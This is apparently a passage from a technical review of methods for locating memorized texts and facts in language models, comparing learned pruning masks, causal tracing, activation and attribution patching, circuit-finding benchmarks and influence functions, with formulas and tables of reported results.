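The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The second line gives a random value in that range, which tends to be higher when m_i is large and closer to either end when the temperature β is low. The third line stretches the range to run from γ = −0.1 to ζ = 1.1, then clips values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1. With β = 2/3, for example, log m_i = 0 gives an exact 0 in 17% of draws, an exact 1 in another 17%, and a value in between in the rest. At log m_i = 4, 92% of draws are exactly 1 and 0.4% are exactly 0.

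Training again freezes the weights and minimizes

ℓ(x, m̄) + λ Σ_l R(m̄^l), where R(m̄^l) = Σ_i sigmoid(log m_i − β log(−γ/ζ))

Each term of R is the probability that neuron i's mask value is above zero, found by solving m̂_i (ζ − γ) + γ > 0 for u_i. The sum is therefore the expected number of active neurons, which, unlike the actual number, changes smoothly with the parameters.

Chang and colleagues use

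A(i) = sigmoid(log m_i) = m_i / (1 + m_i)

as the attribution score. This is the second line of the sampling procedure without the noise and the temperature. Pruning normally keeps the stretching and clipping when it builds the final network, as does *Parametric PDE Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Differentiable L0-Sparse Polynomial Policies* (2024), which uses the same technique to simplify control policies. With the constants above, every score below 1/12 would then become 0 and every score above 11/12 would become 1. That suits a network that has to be small, but a ranking would contain many ties. Slimming does have this problem, since any neurons whose mask values end at exactly 1 share first place.

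Both methods are fast because one backward pass gives the gradients for all mask values. On a text that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorized, Slimming took about 12 seconds and Hard Concrete about a minute, compared with 43 minutes for integrated gradients.

### From a pruned network to a ranking

Freezing the weights is essential for localization but unusual in pruning. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a version in which each weight is the product of a trained number and a randomly drawn mask value, so the remaining weights can adapt as others are removed. If the weights could adapt during localization, the surviving neurons might relearn the text, and the mask would reveal little about where the original model had stored it.

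Pruning for a task also uses many examples, while the adapted methods use one text. The Pythia model has 32 layers of 16,384 FFN neurons, so the mask has 524,288 values, and training fits them to a suffix of 48 tokens. Many masks can probably preserve the suffix about equally well, so the one that training finds depends partly on the penalty, the starting point and the random draws.

Finally, the size of a pruned network depends on λ, whereas a localization method has to fill a fixed budget of neurons in each layer. If the mask keeps 5% of the neurons, or about 819 per layer, and the budget is 0.1%, or 16 per layer, the method returns about a fiftieth of a set that it had trained to work together. If the mask keeps fewer neurons than the budget allows, the method fills the remaining places with neurons that training had discarded. A per-layer budget also conflicts with the penalty, which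 is summed over all layers and so allows a mask to keep many neurons in one layer and hardly any in another.

The main advantage of a learned mask is that it evaluates neurons in combination. Each gradient step uses a model in which other neurons have already been weakened, so a neuron's mask value depends on which others remain. If two neurons are interchangeable, removing them one at a time misses both, but a mask can't lower both to zero without losing the text. If two neurons only work together, keeping just one adds to the penalty without helping to produce the text, so the mask tends to keep or drop both. Chang and colleagues think this is why the pruning-based methods did better in their tests than methods that, as they put it, consider each neuron individually. That description fits removing neurons one at a time better than it fits their version of integrated gradients, which scales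 all the neurons in a layer together, although the masks cover all layers at once.

The scores are therefore valid only for the set of components that the mask covers. To compare the effects of single layers, Chang and colleagues could reuse the scores from their other methods, but they would have had to train new masks for each layer.

*Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* (2024) also uses Hard Concrete masks, in this case to select a small group of neurons jointly involved in reciting personal information such as email addresses. It doesn't cover very large models, and according to the paper, other kinds of information may show a different pattern.

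### Preserving a text and destroying it

Slimming and Hard Concrete train a mask to keep the model's memory of a text while most neurons are off, so they search for a set of neurons that is sufficient to recall it. But researchers often remove the selected neurons to see whether the model forgets the text, which tests whether those neurons are necessary. This is one of Chang's two tests.

The difference matters when a model has interchangeable neurons. Keeping two of them doubles the penalty, so training favors a mask that keeps only one, and removing that one later leaves the other to produce the text. Neurons of general use can also wrongly get high scores, because a model with most of its neurons off still needs them to produce English, and the training objective includes no other texts that would lower their scores. This may partly explain why removing the neurons found with these two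 methods damaged other memorized texts more than removing those found with integrated gradients.

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, trained masks for the opposite purpose. They looked for weights whose *removal* makes GPT-2 models lose a small group of related facts, such as "A house is a building". Their objective is a weighted sum of four terms:

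- a suppression loss, which pushes the remaining model's prediction for the missing word towards giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability
- a maintenance loss on other facts, which keeps the remaining model's predictions close to the original model's
- the same maintenance loss on ordinary text
- a sparsity loss, which keeps the removed part small

The mask covers individual weights, including attention weights, in the upper half of the layers. On seven groups of WordNet facts in the smallest GPT-2, removing the selected 1.4% of these weights raised the model's perplexity on the target facts from 162 to about 753. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so higher values mean that the right word gets a lower probability.) Perplexity on other facts stayed the same, and on ordinary text it rose by 0.5. The upper half of this model has about 42 million such weights,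 so each mask still removed roughly 600,000 of them to suppress between 11 and 19 facts.

The maintenance losses were necessary. When Bayazit and colleagues left out the one for other facts, perplexity rose by about 21,000 on the target facts but also by about 1,700 on other facts, because the mask stopped the model from completing this kind of sentence.

A set that satisfies one criterion may not satisfy the others. *AI Engram* (2026), which borrows its terms from research on biological memory, treats necessity, sufficiency, specificity and reactivation as separate requirements for a memory trace. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, combine the first three in a single training objective. In OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, they trained a mask over FFN neurons and attention heads for each combination of a fact and a task,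 such as answering an open question or choosing from several options. The necessity loss rewards masks when removing the selected components lowers the probability of the right answer to chance. For sufficiency, they replace the subject in the prompt with a placeholder ("France" becomes "xx"), copy in the selected components' activations from the intact prompt, and reward a return to the original probability. A specificity loss penalizes effects on other facts in the same task and on the same fact in other tasks, and a fourth term keeps the selection small.

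In tests on countries' official languages with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, removing the selected components cut accuracy on the target fact and task by 29% to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on everything else changed by no more than 8%. Copying the activations into the corrupted prompt recovered between 69% and 102% of the lost accuracy. These figures come from wordings that Elhelo and colleagues had not used for training.

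The masks for different tasks hardly overlapped, even when the training procedure allowed them to, and Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models encode the same fact separately for different tasks. But the objective makes this outcome more likely, because a component that supports a fact in every task would trigger the specificity penalty, which steers masks away from it. The results show that the models contain components specific to one fact and one task, but a shared store could exist alongside them. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't count how many sets of components encode a fact.

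They also found that a set of components may be necessary for only one way of answering. When Gemma-2 9B was asked which country a landmark is in, removing the components cut accuracy by 20% to 72% if the model answered directly, but by 12% to 30% if it wrote out its reasoning first.

### When the test resembles the training

A deletion test sets the selected neurons to zero and measures the model's loss on the text. Mask training also sets neurons to zero and measures the loss, so a learned mask is trained on something close to the test, while a score based on activation size is not. Chang's comparison includes Hard Concrete because it matches the all-or-nothing test better than Slimming does.

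The pruning-based methods' training only partly resembles the deletion test, because training switches off most of the network and the test switches off less than 1% of it. Chang's other test removes nothing. It plants a text in known weights and checks whether a method finds them, and the pruning-based methods also did best there. The resemblance therefore can't explain all of their success, but it could still inflate their lead in the deletion test. A fairer deletion test would include other reference states, such as average activations, which Chang and colleagues say they did not try.

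Tuning adds to Hard Concrete's advantage, because a method with more settings has more chances to fit the test. Chang and colleagues chose settings for each model based on performance on five texts. They could adjust Hard Concrete's temperature, initial mask value, learning rate, number of training rounds and λ, but for integrated gradients they could adjust only the number of steps, which made no difference. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which proposes a way to isolate memorization during training, used Chang's code for comparison and also tuned on five texts. It selected λ and the number of iterations by the validation loss after removing the neurons found.

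In the GPT-2 experiments, training and testing are even more alike, since both remove the same weights and measure the same facts. Removing random weights raised perplexity on the target facts by only 24, but this comparison doesn't help much because no one had trained the random mask to do damage. The checks that Bayazit and colleagues ran on new wordings and on a new task are more informative.

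They tried 20 other wordings on three of the WordNet groups, and removing the weights raised perplexity on the target facts by 492 to 916. They take this as confirmation because the increases are similar to those for the original wording. But perplexity on the new wordings already averaged 3,231, so it rose by only about 15% to 28%, whereas it more than quadrupled on the original wording. Some of this gap is expected, because the model was already worse at predicting the facts in the new wordings, so removing the weights could do less damage. Still, the masks seem to suppress a particular sentence much more strongly than the fact it expresses.

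For the new task, they removed the weights tied to the facts behind 363 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and trained the damaged model on the test's training questions. The table shows the difference in accuracy on those 363 questions, in percentage points, compared with the intact model after the same training.

| What training could change | Random weights removed | Selected weights removed | Selected neurons removed |
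| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output layer only | −3.2 | −14.4 | −6.6 |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | −1.8 | −4.0 | +1.3 |
| All weights | +2.4 | −3.6 | +1.5 |

Although this test doesn't resemble mask training, the selected weights still did worse than random ones in every row. But the difference is only about two points in the LoRA row, and the selected neurons did no lasting harm once training could change more than the output layer.

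### Settings and seeds

Chang and colleagues found that both of their pruning-based methods were sensitive to the settings. This is unsurprising for λ, which sets how much a neuron must contribute to be kept. If λ is very low, most mask values stay near 1, and if it is very high, the masked model no longer reproduces the text. In both cases, the scores hardly distinguish between neurons. *Memorization Sinks* tried values of 100, 500 and 1,000. A researcher who instead copies a value from another model could get a much worse ranking.

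The random seed matters even with fixed settings. Chang and colleagues repeated their planting test with new seeds and got almost the same average scores, but the seeds determined where they planted each text. The repetition therefore doesn't show whether two masks trained on the same text in the same model would select the same neurons.

Bayazit and colleagues made that comparison for their own masks. They trained three masks with different seeds for each of three groups of facts, and divided the number of weights that two masks had in common by the number that at least one of them contained. The result was 3% to 4%. Two random selections of this size would share about 0.6%, so the agreement is above chance but very low. For masks over whole neurons it was 34% to 44%, against about 2.5% by chance. They then removed the three masks' selections in different combinations:

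| What they removed | Weights: target facts | Weights: other facts | Neurons: target facts | Neurons: other facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One mask's selection | +379 | +0.7 | +396 | +22 |
| Everything in at least one of the three | +1,984 | +45 | +2,743 | +87 |
| Only what all three share | +8 | +4 | +64 | +4 |

The numbers are changes in perplexity. For weights, the shared part has almost no effect, so each mask suppresses the facts mainly through weights that the other two do not remove. The model may store the facts redundantly, and each mask may interrupt their recall at different points. But with 42 million mask values and fewer than 20 facts, there may also be very many combinations of weights that have little to do with storing the facts but whose removal happens to spoil these predictions. The weak effect on new wordings fits the second explanation better. In either case,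 a trained mask gives only one of several locations that work, so anyone who reports one should train several and show how far they agree.

Masking neurons gives more repeatable results but less specific ones. On the WordNet facts, removing the selected neurons raised perplexity on other facts by 22, while removing the same number of random neurons raised it by 8. Bayazit and colleagues suspect superposition is the cause, since removing a neuron that takes part in several unrelated facts affects all of them. Pruning can also select connections between components instead of the components themselves. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) includes a method of this kind, based on edge pruning, in its comparison of localization strategies.

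## From testing causal pathways to ranking components

Causal tracing shows at which layers and token positions a model handles the information it needs for an answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed it specifically for facts, so its purpose doesn't need adapting. But researchers have to make several further choices to turn its map of layers and positions into a ranking of neurons.

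### Three runs of the model

Meng and colleagues start from a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", with the answer "Seattle". They then run the model three times:

- In the clean run, they record the hidden state h_i^(l) at every token position i and layer l. This is the residual stream at that position after that layer.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The model loses much of the information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
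- In the restored run, they add the noise again but put one clean hidden state back in its place. The later layers continue from this mixture.

If P(o) is the probability of the right answer in the clean run and P_*(o) its probability in the corrupted run, the total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of one state are

TE = P(o) − P_*(o)

IE(h_i^(l)) = P_*(o | clean h_i^(l)) − P_*(o)

The indirect effect is the amount of probability recovered by restoring one clean state. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, also reports this recovery as a percentage of the total effect. The percentage is helpful when the noise damages some facts more than others.

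Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) completed correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised it by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model's prediction comes from there.

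A hidden state contains everything that earlier attention blocks and FFNs have written at that position, so this result doesn't single out the FFN in layer 15. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored FFN outputs alone. Restoring a single FFN's output had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers together. The largest average effect was 6.6 points, for a window around layer 17 at the subject's last token. Restoring attention outputs at that token recovered only 1.6 points. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* still uses windows because restoring a single FFN's output has almost no effect.

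Another experiment by Meng and colleagues gives better evidence that the middle FFNs matter. They restored a hidden state but kept the FFNs at that token position fixed to their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The early states therefore seem to act through the middle FFNs. Freezing the attention blocks instead produced no such change.

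The average map doesn't fit every fact. For the fact that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, the decisive states were at "Mitsubishi" rather than at the subject's last word, "Electric".

### How the settings move the site

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much such maps depend on how researchers make them. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts with the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". This let them replace one subject with another instead of adding noise, so the corrupted prompt was still an ordinary sentence.

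In GPT-2 XL, they restored FFN outputs at the subject's last token in windows of five layers. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise but hardly peaked with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

Part of the gap may arise because the two corruptions remove different information. Noise obscures everything about the Eiffel Tower, while replacing it with the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a famous landmark in a European capital. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses those that deal with political leaders in general or make the answer a country.

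Noise also gives the model inputs unlike any in its training data. Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and they normally give that name 0.58 of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", these heads gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one.

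Zhang and Nanda then restored another group of heads, which normally steer the copying heads. This brought back the model's full preference for the right name when they had replaced names, but only about half of it when they had added noise. A component can therefore look unimportant because the noise has disrupted something else its effect depends on. But noise doesn't always exaggerate the peaks. For addition and subtraction in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did.

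The target quantity changed which tokens looked important. Zhang and Nanda compared the probability of the right answer with the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the logit of the other prompt's answer ("Paris" minus "Rome"). The table shows the summed effects at the subject's last token divided by those at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
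| --- | --- | --- |
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens have a larger effect than the last one. This is probably because a modest rise in an answer's logit barely changes its probability when that probability is close to zero, so measuring probability misses weaker contributions. It also misses components that work against the answer. In the sentences about John and Mary, replacing a name reduced the probability of the right answer to 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than another 0.03. As a result, a head known to suppress the right name was detected with the logit difference but not with probability.

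Restoring a window of layers also makes the peak higher. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, the peaks for windows of three, five and ten layers were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as those obtained by summing the single-layer effects. Single layers showed only a weak peak in the middle of the model, or none. Restoring several layers together may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them, or the layers may carry out a step that none of them can do alone. A peak plotted at layer 17 for a ten-layer window therefore means that layers 13 to 22 jointly have an effect, not that layer 17 stores the fact or is the best layer to edit.

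Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise where possible, measuring the logit difference, and trying single layers before windows. A claim that a fact is "in the middle FFNs at the subject's last token" needs support from more than one combination of settings, although Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the results obtained with noise are illusory.

### From a map to a set of neurons

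Ten layers of GPT-2 XL contain 64,000 FFN neurons, and the map doesn't distinguish between them. We can compare the map with a set of neurons from another method by counting how many of those neurons lie in each layer. If they were spread evenly over the 48 layers, about 21% would be in the ten-layer window. Even a much higher share would be weak evidence of agreement, because two methods can select the same layers without sharing any neurons.

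A more precise comparison is to restore one neuron's activation at a time and use the indirect effect as its score. This gives the neuron a separate score at each token position, although its weights are the same at every position. Adding up the scores favours neurons with small effects at many tokens, while taking the maximum favours neurons with one large effect. The *knowledge neurons* library scores only the last position of the prompt, which leaves out the subject tokens, where causal tracing finds the strongest FFN effects. Because they measure effects at different positions, causal tracing and knowledge neurons can identify different layers even if both are right.

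If restoring a whole FFN layer has almost no effect, restoring most single neurons will have even less, and differences between random draws of noise could easily hide it. Replacing the subject instead of adding noise to it avoids this variation.

Meng and colleagues also computed integrated gradients for the same kinds of internal states they had traced. The maps were scattered and highlighted neither the subject's last token nor the middle FFNs. Meng and colleagues see this as favouring causal tracing, but it could also mean that the two methods measure different things.

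### Removing neurons one at a time

Chang and colleagues use the name Zero-Out for ablating one neuron at a time and scoring each by how much the memorization loss rises. These scores give a ranking of neurons without any conversion.

Zero-Out removes a component from an intact run, whereas causal tracing restores one in a damaged run, so the two methods can rank the same neurons in opposite orders. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer, removing one changes nothing, but restoring one when both are missing brings the answer back. Causal tracing would therefore score these neurons higher than Zero-Out would. If the model needs both neurons, removing one destroys the answer, while restoring only one doesn't help, so Zero-Out would give them the higher scores.

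Zero-Out's running time grows with the number of neurons. On one text in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, it took 8.5 hours, or about 17 neurons per second. Testing every pair of the model's 524,288 neurons at that rate would take roughly 250 years.

Pairs matter because single effects need not add up. If E is the effect of an intervention on a set of components, the interaction between components i and j is

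I(i, j) = E({i, j}) − E({i}) − E({j})

If an effect of 1 means the answer is completely removed, the interaction is +1 for two interchangeable neurons and −1 for two that are both necessary. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this interaction in GPT-2 small for pairs of attention heads and pairs of FFN layers, using sentences that test for gender bias. It was clearly different from zero for many pairs. The ten highest-scoring neurons are therefore not necessarily the ten whose joint removal does the most damage.

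### Approximating patching with gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effects of patching every component from one run on each of two prompts and one backward pass. If a is a component's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the other prompt, the estimate is

F(a′) − F(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a

with the gradient taken at a. This is a first-order approximation, which follows the tangent of F at a instead of F itself. For a single neuron, a is the activation h_i. If the reference state is zero, the estimate becomes −h_i ∂F/∂h_i, which approximates Zero-Out for all neurons at once.

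Edge attribution patching scores the connections between components. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so it contributes directly to the input of each later component. If u is the output of the earlier component on the original prompt and u′ its output on the other prompt, the score of its connection to a later component v is

(u′ − u) · ∂F/∂(input of v)

This estimates what would happen if only v received the changed output. The scores of all connections that leave a component, including the direct one to the final prediction, add up to the component's own attribution-patching score, so it is easy to turn connection scores into component scores as long as one keeps their signs. Adding up absolute values can give a different ranking, because a component with a strong positive and a strong negative connection would then rank near the top.

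The approximation works well if the activation changes little between the prompts, or if F is close to a straight line over that range. It fails where the output has levelled off. The ten neurons from the earlier example each add 1 to the logit of "Dublin" and together raise its probability from 0.7% to 99.3%. Removing one lowers the probability by 1.1 percentage points, but the estimate is 0.7 points. Removing all ten lowers it by 98.7 points, but the estimates add up to only 6.6. The estimates would be exactly right in this example if the target quantity were the logit.

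Choosing the logit doesn't remove non-linear steps inside the model. If a later neuron is inactive on the original prompt, the gradient through it can be zero even though the patch would activate it. The approximation also ignores interactions between components, because it computes each gradient with everything else at its original value.

Averaging gradients taken at points between the two prompts can reduce these errors. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested two such versions of attribution patching, both with five steps. The first mixes the input embeddings of the two prompts and runs the whole model on each mixture. The second mixes activations one layer at a time, so the computation it needs also grows with the number of layers. In the first version, the inputs move in a straight line but the activations inside the model generally do not. The component scores in a layer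 therefore need not add up to the total change in the output, whereas with ordinary integrated gradients they would.

### Comparing methods that find circuits

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares such methods on four tasks: finding the indirect object in sentences like the one about John and Mary, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from a dataset called ARC. A method has to find a circuit, meaning the components and connections that carry out the task. Everything outside the circuit then takes the value it has on a counterfactual prompt, which is a changed version of the original. The score of a circuit C in a full model N is its faithfulness

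f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the logit difference in favor of the right answer is as large in the circuit as in the full model.

Mueller and colleagues measured f for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. They report the area between the curve of f and the line f = 1. An area of 0 is best. For a small model they trained to contain a known circuit, they also report the probability that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it. A probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

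| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Easy science, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| The same, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
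| The same, gradients averaged over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |

Exact patching does worse than its approximation in three of the four columns where both have a score. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. They also point out that it measures each connection separately, so its scores may not predict the effect of replacing many connections at once. But the learned mask does evaluate many connections together, and it isn't the best method either.

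Averaging gradients over inputs helps more on some measures than on others. Across all eleven combinations of task and model, it reduces the average distance from the full model only slightly, from 0.08 to 0.07. It raises the average area under the faithfulness curve from 0.93 to 1.56. Methods score higher on this second measure when they find components that help with the right answer, and scores can exceed 1 because a circuit without the harmful components may outperform the full model.

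Whole components probably score low because the benchmark counts each one as all of its outgoing connections, which uses up the budget quickly. The test also uses counterfactual values as its reference state, which favours methods that do the same. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching scored 0.03 with counterfactual values and 0.29 with average activations.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on this benchmark, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from three kinds of edge attribution patching and a pruning method. The averaged scores gave the largest area under the faithfulness curve in all three combinations of task and model they entered, though the lead on the colour questions was only 1.19 to 1.16.

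Nikankin and colleagues noticed that a connection's score can be positive on some examples of a task and negative on others. They filtered out such connections by recomputing the scores on random resamples of the training data. Combined with two changes to how they selected connections, the filter brought the distance from the full model to or below the smallest earlier result in four of nine combinations of task and model, and within 0.03 of it in four more. In the ninth, the colour questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary edge attribution patching. A researcher searching for a single fact with a single prompt couldn't apply this filter, because they would have no other examples on which to check the sign.

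We can learn a good deal from these results about how well the methods find the parts of a model that perform a task, but little about where the model stores facts. The indirect-object sentences and the colour questions ("A box is brown. What color is a box?") both contain the answer. Arithmetic may rely on memorized sums, but these aren't facts about particular people or places.

The science questions require knowledge, but their counterfactual prompts include versions with different answer letters or a different order of answers. Patching between such prompts picks out the components that handle letters and positions, while components that supply the scientific knowledge can behave the same way on both prompts and receive no score. The benchmark also includes facts about cities, such as which continent Paris is on, but only in a separate track for finding directions in hidden vectors. Mueller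 and colleagues also call any dimension of a hidden vector a neuron, so a "neuron" in their results isn't necessarily an FFN neuron.

### Tracing several components at once

Yan and colleagues turned causal tracing into a search for a set of components with a large joint effect. They start from a clean run and replace components with their values from a corrupted run, which is the reverse of what Meng and colleagues did. Each component has a mask value m_i between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

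(1 − m_i) × (its current output) + m_i × (its corrupted output)

Gradient descent then adjusts the mask values to minimize

1/(1 + ℓ) + λ₁ Σ m_i + λ₂ Σ m_i(1 − m_i)

Here ℓ is the effect on the behaviour under study. The λ₁ term keeps the selection small, and the λ₂ term pushes each value towards 0 or 1. Yan and colleagues start all values at 0.5 and gradually strengthen both penalties, stopping when the number of values above 0.5 fits the budget.

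They first looked for attention heads involved in gender bias. When limited to 10% of the heads in GPT-2 medium, the learned mask had an effect of 0.203 on their bias measure. Taking the heads with the highest individual scores gave 0.191. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds the head that most increases the joint effect, gave 0.208 but took about six hours, compared with under two minutes for the mask. Scoring attention heads individually was therefore nearly as effective as selecting them jointly.

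The difference was much larger for facts. Yan and colleagues used 200 facts and searched the FFNs of GPT-2 small and the smaller DistilGPT2. In both models, the learned mask had a far greater effect than the components with the highest individual scores. With a budget of 10%, the best of 1,000 random sets also beat those components. In GPT-2 small, scoring the components individually took 32 hours, while training the mask took about eight minutes.

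The size of the advantage is hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues define the effect on facts as the drop in the probability of the right answer, which can't be more than 1, but some of the values they report exceed 21,000. They must have used another measure for these results, perhaps a ratio. If that measure also rises with the damage, the ranking of the methods still holds, but the reported values don't show how far the probability of the right answer fell.

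In addition, the selected components are coordinates of the FFN's output vector, not FFN neurons in the sense used here. GPT-2 small has 768 such coordinates and 3,072 neurons per layer. Each coordinate sums contributions from all of the layer's neurons, so the selection can't be compared directly with a set of knowledge neurons. Applying the mask to the activations h_i instead would solve this. The search also used all 200 facts together, and nothing in its objective penalizes damage to other knowledge, so it may have found components that are necessary for recalling facts in general. To locate a single fact, one would have to train a mask on several wordings of it and add a penalty for damage to other facts, as Elhelo and colleagues did.

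## From tracing training examples to scoring neurons

Training-data attribution traces a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) does this with influence functions, a technique from robust statistics. This method ranks training examples, so Yu and colleagues had to convert one type of result into the other to compare it with neuron attribution. More recent work avoids this conversion by dividing an example's influence among the model's weights.

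### Influence functions and gradient similarity

Retraining a model without a particular training example and comparing the outputs would measure that example's effect, but doing this for every example would take far too much computation. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*.

Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimize R(θ), the average loss over N training examples. If one example z now counts slightly more, by an amount ε, the best weights shift by Δθ to the point where the gradient of R(θ) + εL(z, θ) is zero. Close to the old minimum, the gradient of R is approximately HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. Therefore

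HΔθ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, so Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z)

Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on a test example x gives the change in that loss per unit of ε:

IF(z, x) = −∇L(x) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

A negative value means that giving z more weight would lower the loss on x, so z helped. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N. Some papers, such as *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), reverse the sign so that helpful examples score high.

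The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss is convex around it. Neither is true of a typical language model. Koh and Liang acknowledge that the theory does not hold for non-convex models, but they argue that approximations are still informative. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight in the model, so in practice researchers can only approximate it.

Gradient similarity leaves the Hessian out:

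GS(z, x) = ∇L(x) · ∇L(z)

One step of gradient descent on z with learning rate η changes the loss on x by about −η GS(z, x), so a high score means that training on z also lowers the loss on x.

The two scores can rank examples differently. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient on the test example is (1, 1), and the gradients on training examples A and B are (3, 0) and (0, 2). Gradient similarity is 3 for A and 2 for B. If the second derivative of R is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, influence with the sign reversed is 0.3 for A and 2 for B. A's influence is smaller because moving the first weight far would greatly increase the loss on the other training examples, so A can move it only slightly.

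Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Yu and colleagues found that the two methods shared more than 80% of their top-ranked training examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models and found almost no correlation between gradient-similarity rankings and a Hessian-based one. Yet for a given test example, they could use one method's scores to predict fairly well which of two documents the other would rank higher. Because their predictor could only keep or reverse the order of the scores, the two rankings probably agree for some test examples and are reversed for others, so the correlations cancel out in the average.

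### Converting in both directions

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, OPT-125m, Pythia-410m and BLOOM-560m, on three tasks. In AVeriTeC (2,768 training examples), the model judges claims against evidence. In MNLI (10,000 sampled examples), it decides whether one sentence follows from another. In CoS-QA (8,767 examples), it answers multiple-choice questions that require common sense. They searched only these fine-tuning examples, so they could not trace anything the models had learned in pretraining to its source.

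Yu and colleagues convert examples to neurons with a method called IA-Neurons (IA stands for instance attribution), which collects the highest-scoring neuron from each of the r most influential training examples. The scores come from the integrated-gradients method of Dai and colleagues. Yu and colleagues also compare IA-Neurons with that method, so some of the overlap between the two comes from the shared scoring.

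NA-Instances (for neuron attribution) goes the other way and ranks training examples by how highly they rank the test example's important neurons. If n_m is the neuron at rank m for a training example t, and s_m is its attribution score there, the example's score is

g(t) = Σ (2^(s_m) − 1) / log₂(m + 1)

The sum includes only the ranks m at which n_m is also one of the test example's important neurons. The formula comes from discounted cumulative gain, a measure of how well a search engine orders its results. Suppose the test example's important neurons are A, B and C.

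| Training example | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A (0.5) | D (0.4) | B (0.3) | 0.414/1 + 0.231/2 | 0.53 |
| 2 | D (0.6) | B (0.5) | C (0.4) | 0.414/1.585 + 0.320/2 | 0.42 |
| 3 | A (0.05) | B (0.04) | C (0.03) | 0.035/1 + 0.028/1.585 + 0.021/2 | 0.06 |

Examples 1 and 2 each share two neurons with the test example, but in example 1 one of the shared neurons ranks first. Example 3 has the same neurons as the test example but still comes last, because its attribution scores are low. The formula also doesn't use the order of A, B and C in the test example.

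### Results on three models

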